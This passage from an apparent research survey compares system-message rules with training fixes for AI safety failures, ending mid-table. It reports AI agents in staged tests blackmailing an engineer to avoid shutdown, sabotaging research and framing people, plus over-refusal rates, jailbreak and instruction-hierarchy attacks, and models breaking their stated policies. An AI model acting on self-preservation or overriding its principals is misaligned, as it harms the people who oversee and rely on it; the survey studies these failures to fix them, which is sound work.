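| Explicit: "Do not write messages designed to deceive their recipient, whatever the stated purpose." | The fake password-reset email under either excuse | Harmless deceptions, such as a cover story for a colleague's surprise party |
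| Explicit with a default: the same rule, plus "If you cannot tell whether a message would deceive its recipient, do not write it." | Doubtful cases too, such as polishing an invoice that may be fake | Genuine password notices and payment reminders, which the assistant cannot verify |

The default is a problem because an office assistant is so often in doubt. For example, it can almost never confirm that an invoice is real. The makers could choose a gentler default, such as asking who the message is from, and add a sentence that permits notices on how to recognise phishing. That sentence would help prevent refusals of harmless requests, as benign counterparts do in training data.

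### What clearer wording changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 72 system messages on 13 models. The messages covered eight priorities: answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following the instruction hierarchy, treating quoted text as data, offering safe help, and analysing harmful text without acting on it. For each priority, they wrote a vague message, an explicit one, and an explicit one with a fallback for doubtful cases, each in three wordings. Each model received the same requests under every message, so changes in its refusals can't be due to differences in the requests.

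| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Which priority the message set | .080 | .286 |
| How clear the message was | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

The figures are partial eta squared, which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The system message had much more effect on how readily a model refused than on how well its refusals separated harmful from benign requests.

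All 13 models refused more readily when the system message put refusal first than when it put answering first. The average c was 0.30 with refusal first and 0.55 with answering first. A model with the overall average d' of about 2.37 would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of benign ones with refusal first, compared with 74% and 4% with answering first.

Clearer messages had a similar effect. The average c was 0.51 with vague messages, 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with explicit ones that included a fallback, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. At those averages, refusals of harmful requests rise from 75% to 80%, and refusals of benign ones rise from 4.6% to 5.8%. These changes are modest, but a developer who measured only the harmful requests would see the improvement and miss the increase in benign refusals.

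The fallbacks were milder than the office assistant's. Gupta and Tanwisuth describe the fallback as refusing by default, but the refusal messages in their appendix include an instruction to ask a clarifying question when intent is unclear. A rule that actually refuses by default might lower c further.

The evidence is much stronger for open models than for the leading commercial ones. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests under each message, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 because of cost. The pattern held when Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, but only 8 of those requests were harmful.

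System messages that asked for safe help raised the share of responses that gave it from 2.8% to 6.8%, but these figures are not very reliable because the researchers labeled the responses with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model agreed with a human rater on 18 of the 21 responses the rater called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 the rater called safe help.

*Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also found that refusal rates depended heavily on the model. It tested five small models with the same system message, which asked for helpful, honest and safe answers. In one test, Llama-2-7B-chat refused all the harmful requests and 70% of the safe ones, while Phi-3.5-mini refused 10% of the harmful requests and 3% of the safe ones.

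This leaves open how a narrow rule performs, because Gupta and Tanwisuth's messages set general priorities and their tests cover harms that models already learn about in training. The office assistant's rule adds information that isn't in the weights, which is that this operator forbids usable phishing emails even for staff exercises. That information could well raise d' on the requests the rule covers, but the makers would have to measure this on their own harmful requests and benign counterparts.

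### Why a system message outranks a user

A system message takes priority over the user's words only because developers train models to treat it that way. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that this learned priority can fail by accident or under attack. How well a rule against phishing emails holds therefore depends on how well the model has been trained to put it above the user's request.

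Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) described OpenAI's standard early method in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They argued that models often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than text from users or web pages, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source. When instructions were compatible, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had appeared at the highest rank. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to respond as if the lower-ranked text were absent, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some benign requests.

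Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. The order is system, developer, user, then tool output. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and C_i the set that satisfies the instructions at rank i. Then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap, and B_i = B_{i−1} if they do not.

With the explicit phishing rule at the top, B₁ contains only responses without a deceptive message. A user's request for a fake reset email does not overlap with B₁, so the model should disregard it. The claim about a staff exercise doesn't change this, because the rule applies whatever the stated purpose. The model should still follow a request to reply in Spanish, since that overlaps with B₁.

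Guo and colleagues trained this behaviour into GPT-5-Mini using RL on deliberately simple tasks, such as never revealing a PIN or writing only valid JSON. A short program could check each answer, which left little room to exploit a grader. During training, an attacker model wrote the conflicting lower-ranked messages and revised them against the current version of the model. Other tasks contained requests that only looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure.

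| | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The training tasks left out harmful requests because a program can't grade them reliably. Even so, with a safety policy in its system message, the trained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5-Mini. It was safer than the original model in every category, even when both had the policy, and adding the policy largely preserved its helpfulness. Ranking instructions seems to be a fairly general skill that carries over from PINs to safety policies.

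This balance depended on the tasks that penalised refusal. Without them, the model's safety score rose slightly, from 0.957 to 0.974, but helpfulness on the same safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

The 127 paid human attackers worked on the same types of task that the model was trained on, so their results don't show how well a phishing rule would hold up. The training also did not improve how the model handled conflicts between system and developer messages, which matters when a provider writes one and an operator writes the other. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) explores another kind of training data, running pairs of text-processing instructions as programs to generate preference pairs.

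### Long conversations

A model may stop following a rule as the conversation gets longer, even without an attack. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because of how attention works. At each step, an attention head divides a fixed total weight among all the earlier tokens, so the system message tends to get a smaller share as messages accumulate, unless the model has learned to give it extra weight.

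*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models keep following users' constraints over 50 turns. When a user set one constraint at the start, accuracy fell by 26% on average across the models tested, and by at most 12% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The constraints came from users and concerned style and format, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well models keep following safety rules in a system message.

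*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports more than 4,400 trials with 12 models. As conversations went on, the models obeyed prohibitions in the system message less often but kept following requirements. Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but followed requirements every time. Most refusal rules are prohibitions, so an operator who sees the assistant still adding the required company signature at turn 16 could wrongly conclude that the rule against phishing also still works. Rewriting that rule as a requirement, for example that every draft must name its true sender, might keep it working longer, but the makers would need to test that.

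Agents on newer models have a related problem. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of tasks safely when the relevant safety constraint was explicit in a long context. When it had to recover the constraint from earlier in the history, the rate fell by 12.4 percentage points.

Restating the rule restored compliance in Gamage's trials, and *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often brings compliance back to 90–100%. In the *GHOST* experiments, however, a prompt reminder helped only a little. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off instead of growing without limit, and that reminders lowered the level. For the office assistant, software could reinsert the phishing rule every few turns, though this would add some text.

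### Many rules at once

Each red-team finding can add another rule to the system message, so rules accumulate. Mu, Lu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 checkable rules in real system messages from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. When they gave models from 2024 and early 2025 up to 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that", pass rates approached zero.

Simple multiplication explains much of this. If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all ten only 60% of the time. In tests of 15 models, Vasileva (2026), *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that failures were nearly independent. GPT-5.5 did best, but its chance of satisfying every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints. For twelve models, it fell below 50% at three or fewer. Eliav (2026), *Prompt Design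 at Scale*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, with up to 160 rules. With 80 rules, no response from any model followed them all.

These results exaggerate the problem for safety rules. The constraints concerned wording and format, and all of them applied to every response. A phishing rule matters only when someone asks for a deceptive message, so the success rate for a single rule is the better guide. In Vasileva's data, that rate averaged 72% with one constraint and fell to about 92% of its previous value with each one added:

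average success rate with k constraints ≈ 72% × 0.922^(k−1)

At eight constraints, the figure was 41%. Models still did well on constraints that required only one yes-or-no decision, and refusing to write a phishing email may be more like those than like keeping an exact word count for a whole essay.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes the failures to interference between instructions rather than to each instruction failing independently. The two explanations may fit different system messages. Vasileva excluded combinations that no response could satisfy, while a real system message may contain both "always complete the user's draft" and the phishing rule. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* tests a method in which a model rewrites the whole set of instructions, merging duplicates and stating which rule takes priority in a conflict. This is worth doing after every few findings,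 provided someone repeats the tests on the rewritten version.

The effect of the rules' location is less predictable. Eliav found that moving 160 rules from the user's message to the system message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one.

### Operators who remove the rule

An operator who writes a new system message may leave the rule out, or drop it by accident while shortening a long message or copying an older version.

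With open weights, whoever runs the model controls the entire sequence of tokens. Some models come with a default system message in their chat template, but anyone can replace or delete it. A developer who releases weights therefore can't rely on a system-message rule to fix a failure for everyone. Only behaviour trained into the weights comes with every copy of the model, and further training may remove even that.

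Agents that can act also need protection outside the prompt. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an explicit warning in the prompt reduced unsafe actions by most models, but the benefit varied with the model and the type of risk. If the office assistant could send emails, its makers could also require a person to approve each message to a large group of staff, a check that would work even if the rule were missing.

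### Repairs at OpenAI and xAI

When GPT-4o began flattering its users in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system message as a stopgap until it could restore the older model. The rollback followed so soon that it's hard to tell how well the new wording would have worked alone, or what side effects it would have had.

At xAI, the system prompt was a source of failures. In May 2025, the company announced that someone had changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X without authorisation, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

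In July the bot posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. On 12 July, xAI said the cause was an update to code upstream of the language model, and that the update had been active for 16 hours. During that time the bot received old instructions not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI ran experiments to identify the lines responsible, then removed the outdated code. These few sentences had affected how the bot responded to extremist posts without any change to the model's weights.

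Days later, xAI changed the prompt of its new model, Grok 4, to fix two faults. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a meme about the July incident. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said. xAI announced the changes on 15 July, less than a week after the model's release. A new training run would have taken far longer. However, xAI gave no figures on how well the changes worked or whether they affected other answers.

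OpenAI's 2026 instruction against goblins in Codex was also a stopgap, because the habit itself remained in GPT-5.5's weights.

### Policies that software writes or learns

A model can help write the rules. The system in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a one-sentence description of a domain. It searches the web, extracts rules, removes duplicates and vague rules, sorts the rest into sections, and plans its next searches to fill the gaps. Another model then receives the policy in its context and uses it to classify content as safe or unsafe.

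With Llama 3.1 8B as the classifier, the average F1 score was 0.752 with the short description, 0.792 with the generated policy, and 0.707 with six labelled examples in place of a policy. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed violations and false alarms lower it.

In a test on advertisements, the generated section on misrepresentation scored 0.727, close to the 0.740 of the experts' version. The generated section on financial claims scored only 0.597, against 0.833 for the experts' version, because those rules depended on the company's own standards. The office assistant's ban on phishing emails for staff exercises is also a company standard, so a web search would probably miss it. Because Wu and colleagues tested content moderation, their results may not carry over fully to chat models. A policy that helps a classifier may work less well as a system message.

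*Sysformer* learns the system message instead of writing it. A small added network adjusts the numbers that represent the system message for each user request, while the main model's weights stay frozen. Training makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests and to answer safe ones normally.

On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of safe requests fell from 30% to 3%, and refusals of harmful ones fell from 100% to 97%. With Gupta and Tanwisuth's correction for rates of 100%, d' rises from about 2.6 to 3.3 and c from −0.8 to 0. The exact values are uncertain because the test had only 30 requests of each kind, but a message that adapts to the request can apparently help a model distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, as well as change how often it refuses.

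Unlike a written rule, this method needs training data and access to the model's internals, and nobody can read the learned message to check its instructions. Sharma and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method improved resistance to jailbreaks only after they added examples of 6 of their 16 attack types to the training data.

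## Training a written policy into the model

Developers can train a model to behave as if a rule were always in its system message, so that the rule still applies when an operator deletes it. Some now also train the model on the reasons behind the rule.

### Context distillation step by step

The makers of the office assistant already have a rule against deceptive messages. To move its effect into the weights by context distillation, they would do the following:

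1. Put the rule in the system message.
2. Give the assistant a varied set of requests, both harmful and benign, and sample its responses.
3. Discard the bad responses, such as phishing emails that slipped through and refusals to write honest notices.
4. Delete the rule from every remaining example.
5. Fine-tune the assistant on what is left.

Let θ₀ be the original weights and, as before, s and s′ the system message without and with the rule. Steps 2 and 5 draw responses y from P_θ₀(y | s′, u) and then minimise the average of

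−log P_θ(y | s, u)

Without step 3, this average is lowest when P_θ(y | s, u) equals P_θ₀(y | s′, u) for every response, so the new model without the rule responds exactly as the old one did with it. The new model also reproduces the old one's mistakes, including the wrong refusals of honest notices that a crude rule can cause. Filtering lets the trained model do better than the prompted one, provided that the filter separates good responses from bad. But if every response to a request is bad, the filter removes that request from the data, and it may be one the model most needs to learn.

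Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced context distillation in 2021. They had a long prompt of sample conversations that made a model more helpful, honest and harmless, and they distilled it into the model so that it would not take up part of the context every time. Meta used the method for safety in Llama 2 (2023). It put a short instruction to be safe and responsible before adversarial requests, and kept the new response only if a reward model scored it above the original. Meta did not apply the method to ordinary requests because it could make those responses worse and cause false refusals.

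### Correcting the model on its own responses

Safety training often lowers a model's reasoning ability, an effect researchers call the safety tax. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, attribute part of it to training on fixed responses. Even if the model wrote those responses itself, it did so with an instruction in its context. When the model is used without that instruction, it may start a response quite differently and reach a point the training data never covered.

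The method has the current model answer each request without any safety instruction. A frozen copy of the original model then receives a safety instruction, the same request and the response so far. At every position in the response, the copy computes a probability for each possible next token, and training moves the current model's probabilities towards the copy's. The instruction encourages refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for benign ones.

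The gap between the two at one position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens v, p_T is the frozen copy's probability and p_S the current model's. (Fu and colleagues averaged this with the divergence in the other direction.) Suppose the office assistant is about to answer a phishing request, and the only likely first words are "I" and "Sure". If the copy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the assistant gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is about 0.79. At a later position where the two agree, it is zero and nothing changes. Ordinary SFT, by contrast, also trains the model to reproduce the particular wording of the rest of the response.

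On 500 harmful requests, a small Qwen model diverged most from its instructed copy over the first ten tokens, and the divergence faded after about the thirtieth. This fits earlier evidence that refusal depends heavily on how a response begins.

The method needs an instruction that changes the copy's behaviour. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidates and measured how often each one turned an unsafe response into a safe one, its "teacher flip rate". They then tested three instructions with flip rates from 9% to 78%. On each of three models, a higher flip rate went with fewer harmful responses after training, and over-refusal did not rise with it. Developers can therefore use the flip rate to compare draft rules before training anything.

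The table shows average results for five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The reasoning score is the mean across five tests of mathematics, science and coding.

| Training | Harmful responses | Benign requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SFT on a larger model's responses (SafeChain) | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| Ordinary context distillation (ThinkSafe) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
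| On-policy self-distillation | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

Ordinary context distillation lowered the models' reasoning scores by about 3.5 points, while the on-policy version lowered them by less than half a point. Both methods still led to over-refusal. On Qwen3-1.7B, the on-policy version refused 11.9% of benign requests, compared with 4.6% for ordinary distillation, so some of its extra safety there may come from refusing more readily.

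Fu and colleagues present the comparison as a test of on-policy training alone, but the two methods also differed in their instructions. Their method used a specially selected instruction and a separate one for benign requests, while ThinkSafe sampled its benign responses without any instruction. Either difference could account for part of the gain.

Results against attacks were mixed. On two of the models, no prefilling attack succeeded. But against an attacker that revises its prompt after each attempt, the on-policy version did worse than ordinary distillation on three of the five models.

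### Anthropic's repair of misbehaviour in staged dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI agents from several companies faced fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent reads company emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, threatened to expose the affair. The user had not made a harmful request for the models to refuse. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail what worked when Anthropic tried to fix this behavior.

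The researchers first tried the obvious approach, training on situations like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of staged dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

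| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses sampled under an added instruction | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | – | 19% |

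The first dataset reduced the rate surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%, even though every example demonstrated the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in its reinforcement learning worked even less well, probably because that model evaluated such situations poorly.

The third row is context distillation. The researchers added an instruction to the system prompt while sampling and removed it before training. The best instruction told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception, argue openly against rules it found unjust, and leave the final decision to humans. The assistant didn't misbehave with or without the instruction, but with it, the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations, where otherwise it might ignore the chance to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that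 models learn more from examples of good reasoning than from examples of good behaviour alone. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since results were similar after they cut the datasets they re-tested to 8,000 transcripts each. But the instruction may also have changed the responses in other ways, such as by making the assistant more deferential, and the experiment can't separate those changes from the effect of the reasoning.

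(An appendix describes a variation in which the prompt used for training told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, while the response stayed well behaved. This lowered the misbehaviour rate further.)

#### Advice to users

The most efficient dataset looked nothing like the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number because it doesn't know the grid, and suggests letting the software take easily reversible steps immediately while people approve anything that could cut off power.

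Claude wrote this data too, using Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. It invented dilemmas based on sections of the constitution, then drafted and revised the user's message. It then answered the message with instructions to follow the constitution, and rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant section.

Three million tokens of this advice did as well as 85 million tokens of staged dilemmas. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, close to where it had started, whereas leaving out the revision of the user's message raised the rate only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Changing the topic and sampling under an instruction were therefore not enough without the final rewrite. For anyone copying the method, effort seems best spent on the quality of the responses.

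The advice-trained model also scored best on overall misaligned behaviour in an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many more situations than the three dilemmas. Models trained on the staged dilemmas did worse on the audit, even though the larger of those datasets had produced an equally low rate on the dilemmas.

Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged dilemmas, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on them. Training on the test lowered the score but made the test a poorer guide to the model's behavior elsewhere.

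#### Documents and stories

In another set of experiments, researchers taught the model about the constitution before it learned to chat. They trained a base model, which had learned only to continue text, on documents written by Claude. These included imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution, and fiction about AIs that behave well. The researchers then gave the model a short round of ordinary chat training.

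Training on a large collection of such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters, and suspect that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

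Training on documents taught the model the contents of the constitution better than training on the same information rewritten as chat. The proposed explanation is that a base model has already been trained to learn facts from documents, while chat examples mostly teach it how to use facts it already has. Training a model to answer questions about unfamiliar facts may also teach it that an assistant makes things up.

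Experimental models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, which is some reassurance that models don't just learn to recite it without acting on it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

These gains persisted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. In a separate experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to such tasks but left the harmful user requests unchanged. Although the tools were of no use for the requests, the model improved somewhat faster on the staged dilemmas, so part of the original problem may have been that safety training always looked like plain chat.

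#### A gap in coverage or a bad incentive?

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original failure. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have spread from training on other abilities. They favour the third explanation, that safety training didn't cover situations like these, so the model fell back on expectations from its initial training on large amounts of text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

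Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was chat without tools, but the failures occurred in agents that used tools. In a sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI was not named Claude, as if the safety training applied only to that character. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour without any change to the later safety data.

The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model that wasn't trained on the new documents, which would be odd if reinforcement learning had caused the problem. But the reinforcement learning in this experiment used only harmlessness tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether training on other abilities contributed.

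The right fix depends on whether the fault is narrow or broad. For a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak, Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on the kind of input that causes it. They regard blackmail as a symptom of a broader fault, so training on the inputs that lead to it may stop the blackmail without fixing that fault.

A developer doesn't always know at first which kind of fault its model has. The office assistant wrote phishing emails when told they were for a staff exercise, and almost as readily when told a manager had approved them. The fault may be limited to phishing. If the assistant also accepts unverifiable excuses for other requests, such as releasing payroll records, the fault is accepting such excuses in general, and more phishing demonstrations would be the wrong remedy. The makers could test this before training by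 trying the same excuses on requests unrelated to phishing.

All the evidence comes from Claude models, mostly small and mid-sized ones, made by the company the researchers work for. The researchers warn that other developers' models may respond differently. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from exploiting badly designed rewards.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI uses context distillation to teach a model to consult a safety policy from memory. In deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced in 2024, a reasoning model receives a request together with the text of the relevant policy. It works through the policy in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on both the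 reasoning and the answers. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that can see the policy.

Unlike ordinary context distillation, this method includes reasoning in the training text. If the office assistant is trained only on refusals, it may rely on a shortcut such as the word "exercise". If the training text also contains "the policy forbids usable phishing emails whatever the purpose, and this email would work on a real victim", the model learns to write out the rule and apply it before it decides.

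Training a written policy into a model doesn't remove everything the model learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models, consistent with Anthropic's account of a model falling back on its initial training.

### Learning when the policy applies

A model that has learned to reason about rules may apply them where none are needed. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to beat his wife at checkers. A model trained on STAR-1's rule-based reasoning, with benign examples included, connected the question with the policy on harassment and discrimination. It reasoned that winning might be a way to belittle her, and refused.

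Their alternative keeps the rules out of the weights. The model has a tool for looking up a document of 107 rules in 21 categories, and learns when to use the tool and how to judge whether a rule applies. In the checkers case, the model looked up the rules, decided that the user simply wanted to win a board game, and gave him tips.

The training starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 3,500 examples. In some of them, the model answers a sensitive but harmless request without looking anything up. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for responding safely and for answering harmless requests, an approach similar to OpenAI's rule-based rewards.

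During this second stage the model came to look up the rules more and more. If six of eight sampled responses use the tool and all eight are equally good, most of the updates still favour using it, simply because there are more of them. The researchers therefore gave the rarer behaviour more weight. The weight of each response is proportional to

(n / n_m)^0.5

where n is the number of responses in the group and n_m is the number that made the same choice about using the tool. After scaling so that the average is 1, the six responses that use the tool get a weight of about 0.85 each and the other two about 1.46. A direct penalty for looking up rules was much too blunt. Even a small one led the model to stop consulting them for sensitive requests altogether, within 50 training steps.

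| Qwen3-8B | Safe responses | Harmless requests refused | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety instruction | 68.9% | 5.1% | – |
| Rule lookup, no training | 96.6% | 22.7% | 83.2% |
| STAR-1 with benign examples | 84.7% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| Rule lookup after SFT | 97.2% | 15.0% | 81.3% |
| Rule lookup after SFT and reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% | 80.8% |

The last row is impressive because the model became much safer than the original and refused slightly fewer harmless requests. Two features of the experiment probably make this result look better than it is. Qwen3-Guard both supplied the main rewards in training and judged the final responses. The sensitive training requests came from OR-Bench, whose hardest requests also made up one of the five over-refusal tests. Refusals on that test fell from 43.8% to 5.2% during reinforcement learning, which accounts for more than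 two-thirds of the improvement in the average. Refusals on the other four tests also fell, but by less.

Wang and colleagues found no sign that training a model to reason about safety improves its general reasoning, and the scores in the last column fall slightly. The reweighting mainly helped these scores. In a comparison on the smaller Qwen3-4B, it raised the reasoning score from 76.5% to 79.1%, but its over-refusal rate was 6.0%, compared with 4.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

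Because the rules stay in a separate document, a developer could in principle revise them without retraining the model. But an operator who leaves out either the document or the tool loses much of the protection, as with a system message.

### Stated policy and actual behaviour

A model that can state a policy may still break it. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their policies for 45 categories of potentially harmful request. Another model sorted the descriptions into types, such as absolute refusal, refusal with exceptions, or too vague to test. Mittal then gave the four models requests from public benchmarks in fresh conversations and calculated how often their behaviour matched the stated rule.

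| Model | Categories with a claimed absolute refusal | Categories with no testable rule | Consistency | Harmful prompts refused, original wording | Harmful prompts refused, altered wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 0% | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0% | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 0% | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 44% | 29% | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |

In most mismatches, a model complied with a request from a category it had claimed to refuse entirely. Altered wordings, including slang, misspellings and translations, sharply lowered refusal rates. The reasoning model, o4-mini, was by far the most consistent, but it gave no usable description of its policy for 13 of the 45 categories, in some cases declining to discuss it at all. If those categories counted as zero, its score would be 0.57, about the same as GPT-4.1's.

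Some mismatches are not safety failures. DeepSeek's stated policy was to always refuse religious proselytising, but it then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The post was harmless, so the fault lay in the stated policy rather than the behaviour. The questions also pressed for concrete rules, which may have led the models to state firmer commitments than they otherwise would. DeepSeek-V3.1 was both the main judge and one of the four models, though a second judge agreed with 87% of its classifications. Mittal also counted requests blocked by Microsoft's content filter as refusals, so some refusals came from the filter rather than the model.

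All four models are old, and newer ones may describe their own behaviour more accurately, but the warning still applies to anyone who has just distilled a policy. Suppose the office assistant's makers ask whether it writes phishing emails for staff exercises, and it answers with a firm "no". Kutasov and colleagues found that recall and behaviour improve together, so the answer is some evidence that the assistant will refuse. The evidence is weak, though, and the makers still need to send it such requests.

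Developers' own documents describe a similar gap. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the same admission when it revised the Model Spec in October 2026.

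### OpenAI's reorganised Model Spec

The October 2026 revision brings OpenAI's written policy a little closer to Anthropic's interest in reasons. It organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Red-team findings often come from such situations.

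OpenAI has kept rules in its Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an updated chain of command, which decides whose instructions apply when they conflict, and firm safety boundaries that developers and users must work within. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. On this reading, the document still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character, and the difference may even have grown.

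The new text also limits how far a model may go beyond its instructions. The model may consider what a user would want after further thought, and mention a consequence the user seems to have missed. But it may not treat its prediction of the user's choice as the user's decision.

Constantin says OpenAI is testing new ways to train these values into its models. The revision therefore shows what the company is aiming for, but it isn't evidence that values work better than rules in training. Anthropic's experiments do provide some evidence of that.

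Mowshowitz's more practical complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. Training on them would have the same weakness as training on refusal demonstrations that fit several rules. The office assistant would learn very little from a blatant request for a scam email. It would learn more from a request for a harmless quiz in which staff try to spot the fake among five short messages, because it would have to work out whether the reason for the rule applies.

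## Choosing between a training fix and a system-message rule

A developer choosing between the two fixes needs to know which one prevents the failure more often and how many legitimate requests each would block. Only a few experiments have tested both on the same failure, and their results differ on which works better.

### Experiments that tried both

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to refuse requests about suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence supportively, offering some practical advice and a helpline instead of a blunt "no". They wrote a long system message for Qwen3.5-27B that describes the four parts of such a refusal and gives strategies, helplines and examples for each topic. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on 7,019 requests paired with refusals in this style. They then ran the XSTest benchmark, which covers many other topics.

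| Qwen3.5-27B | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
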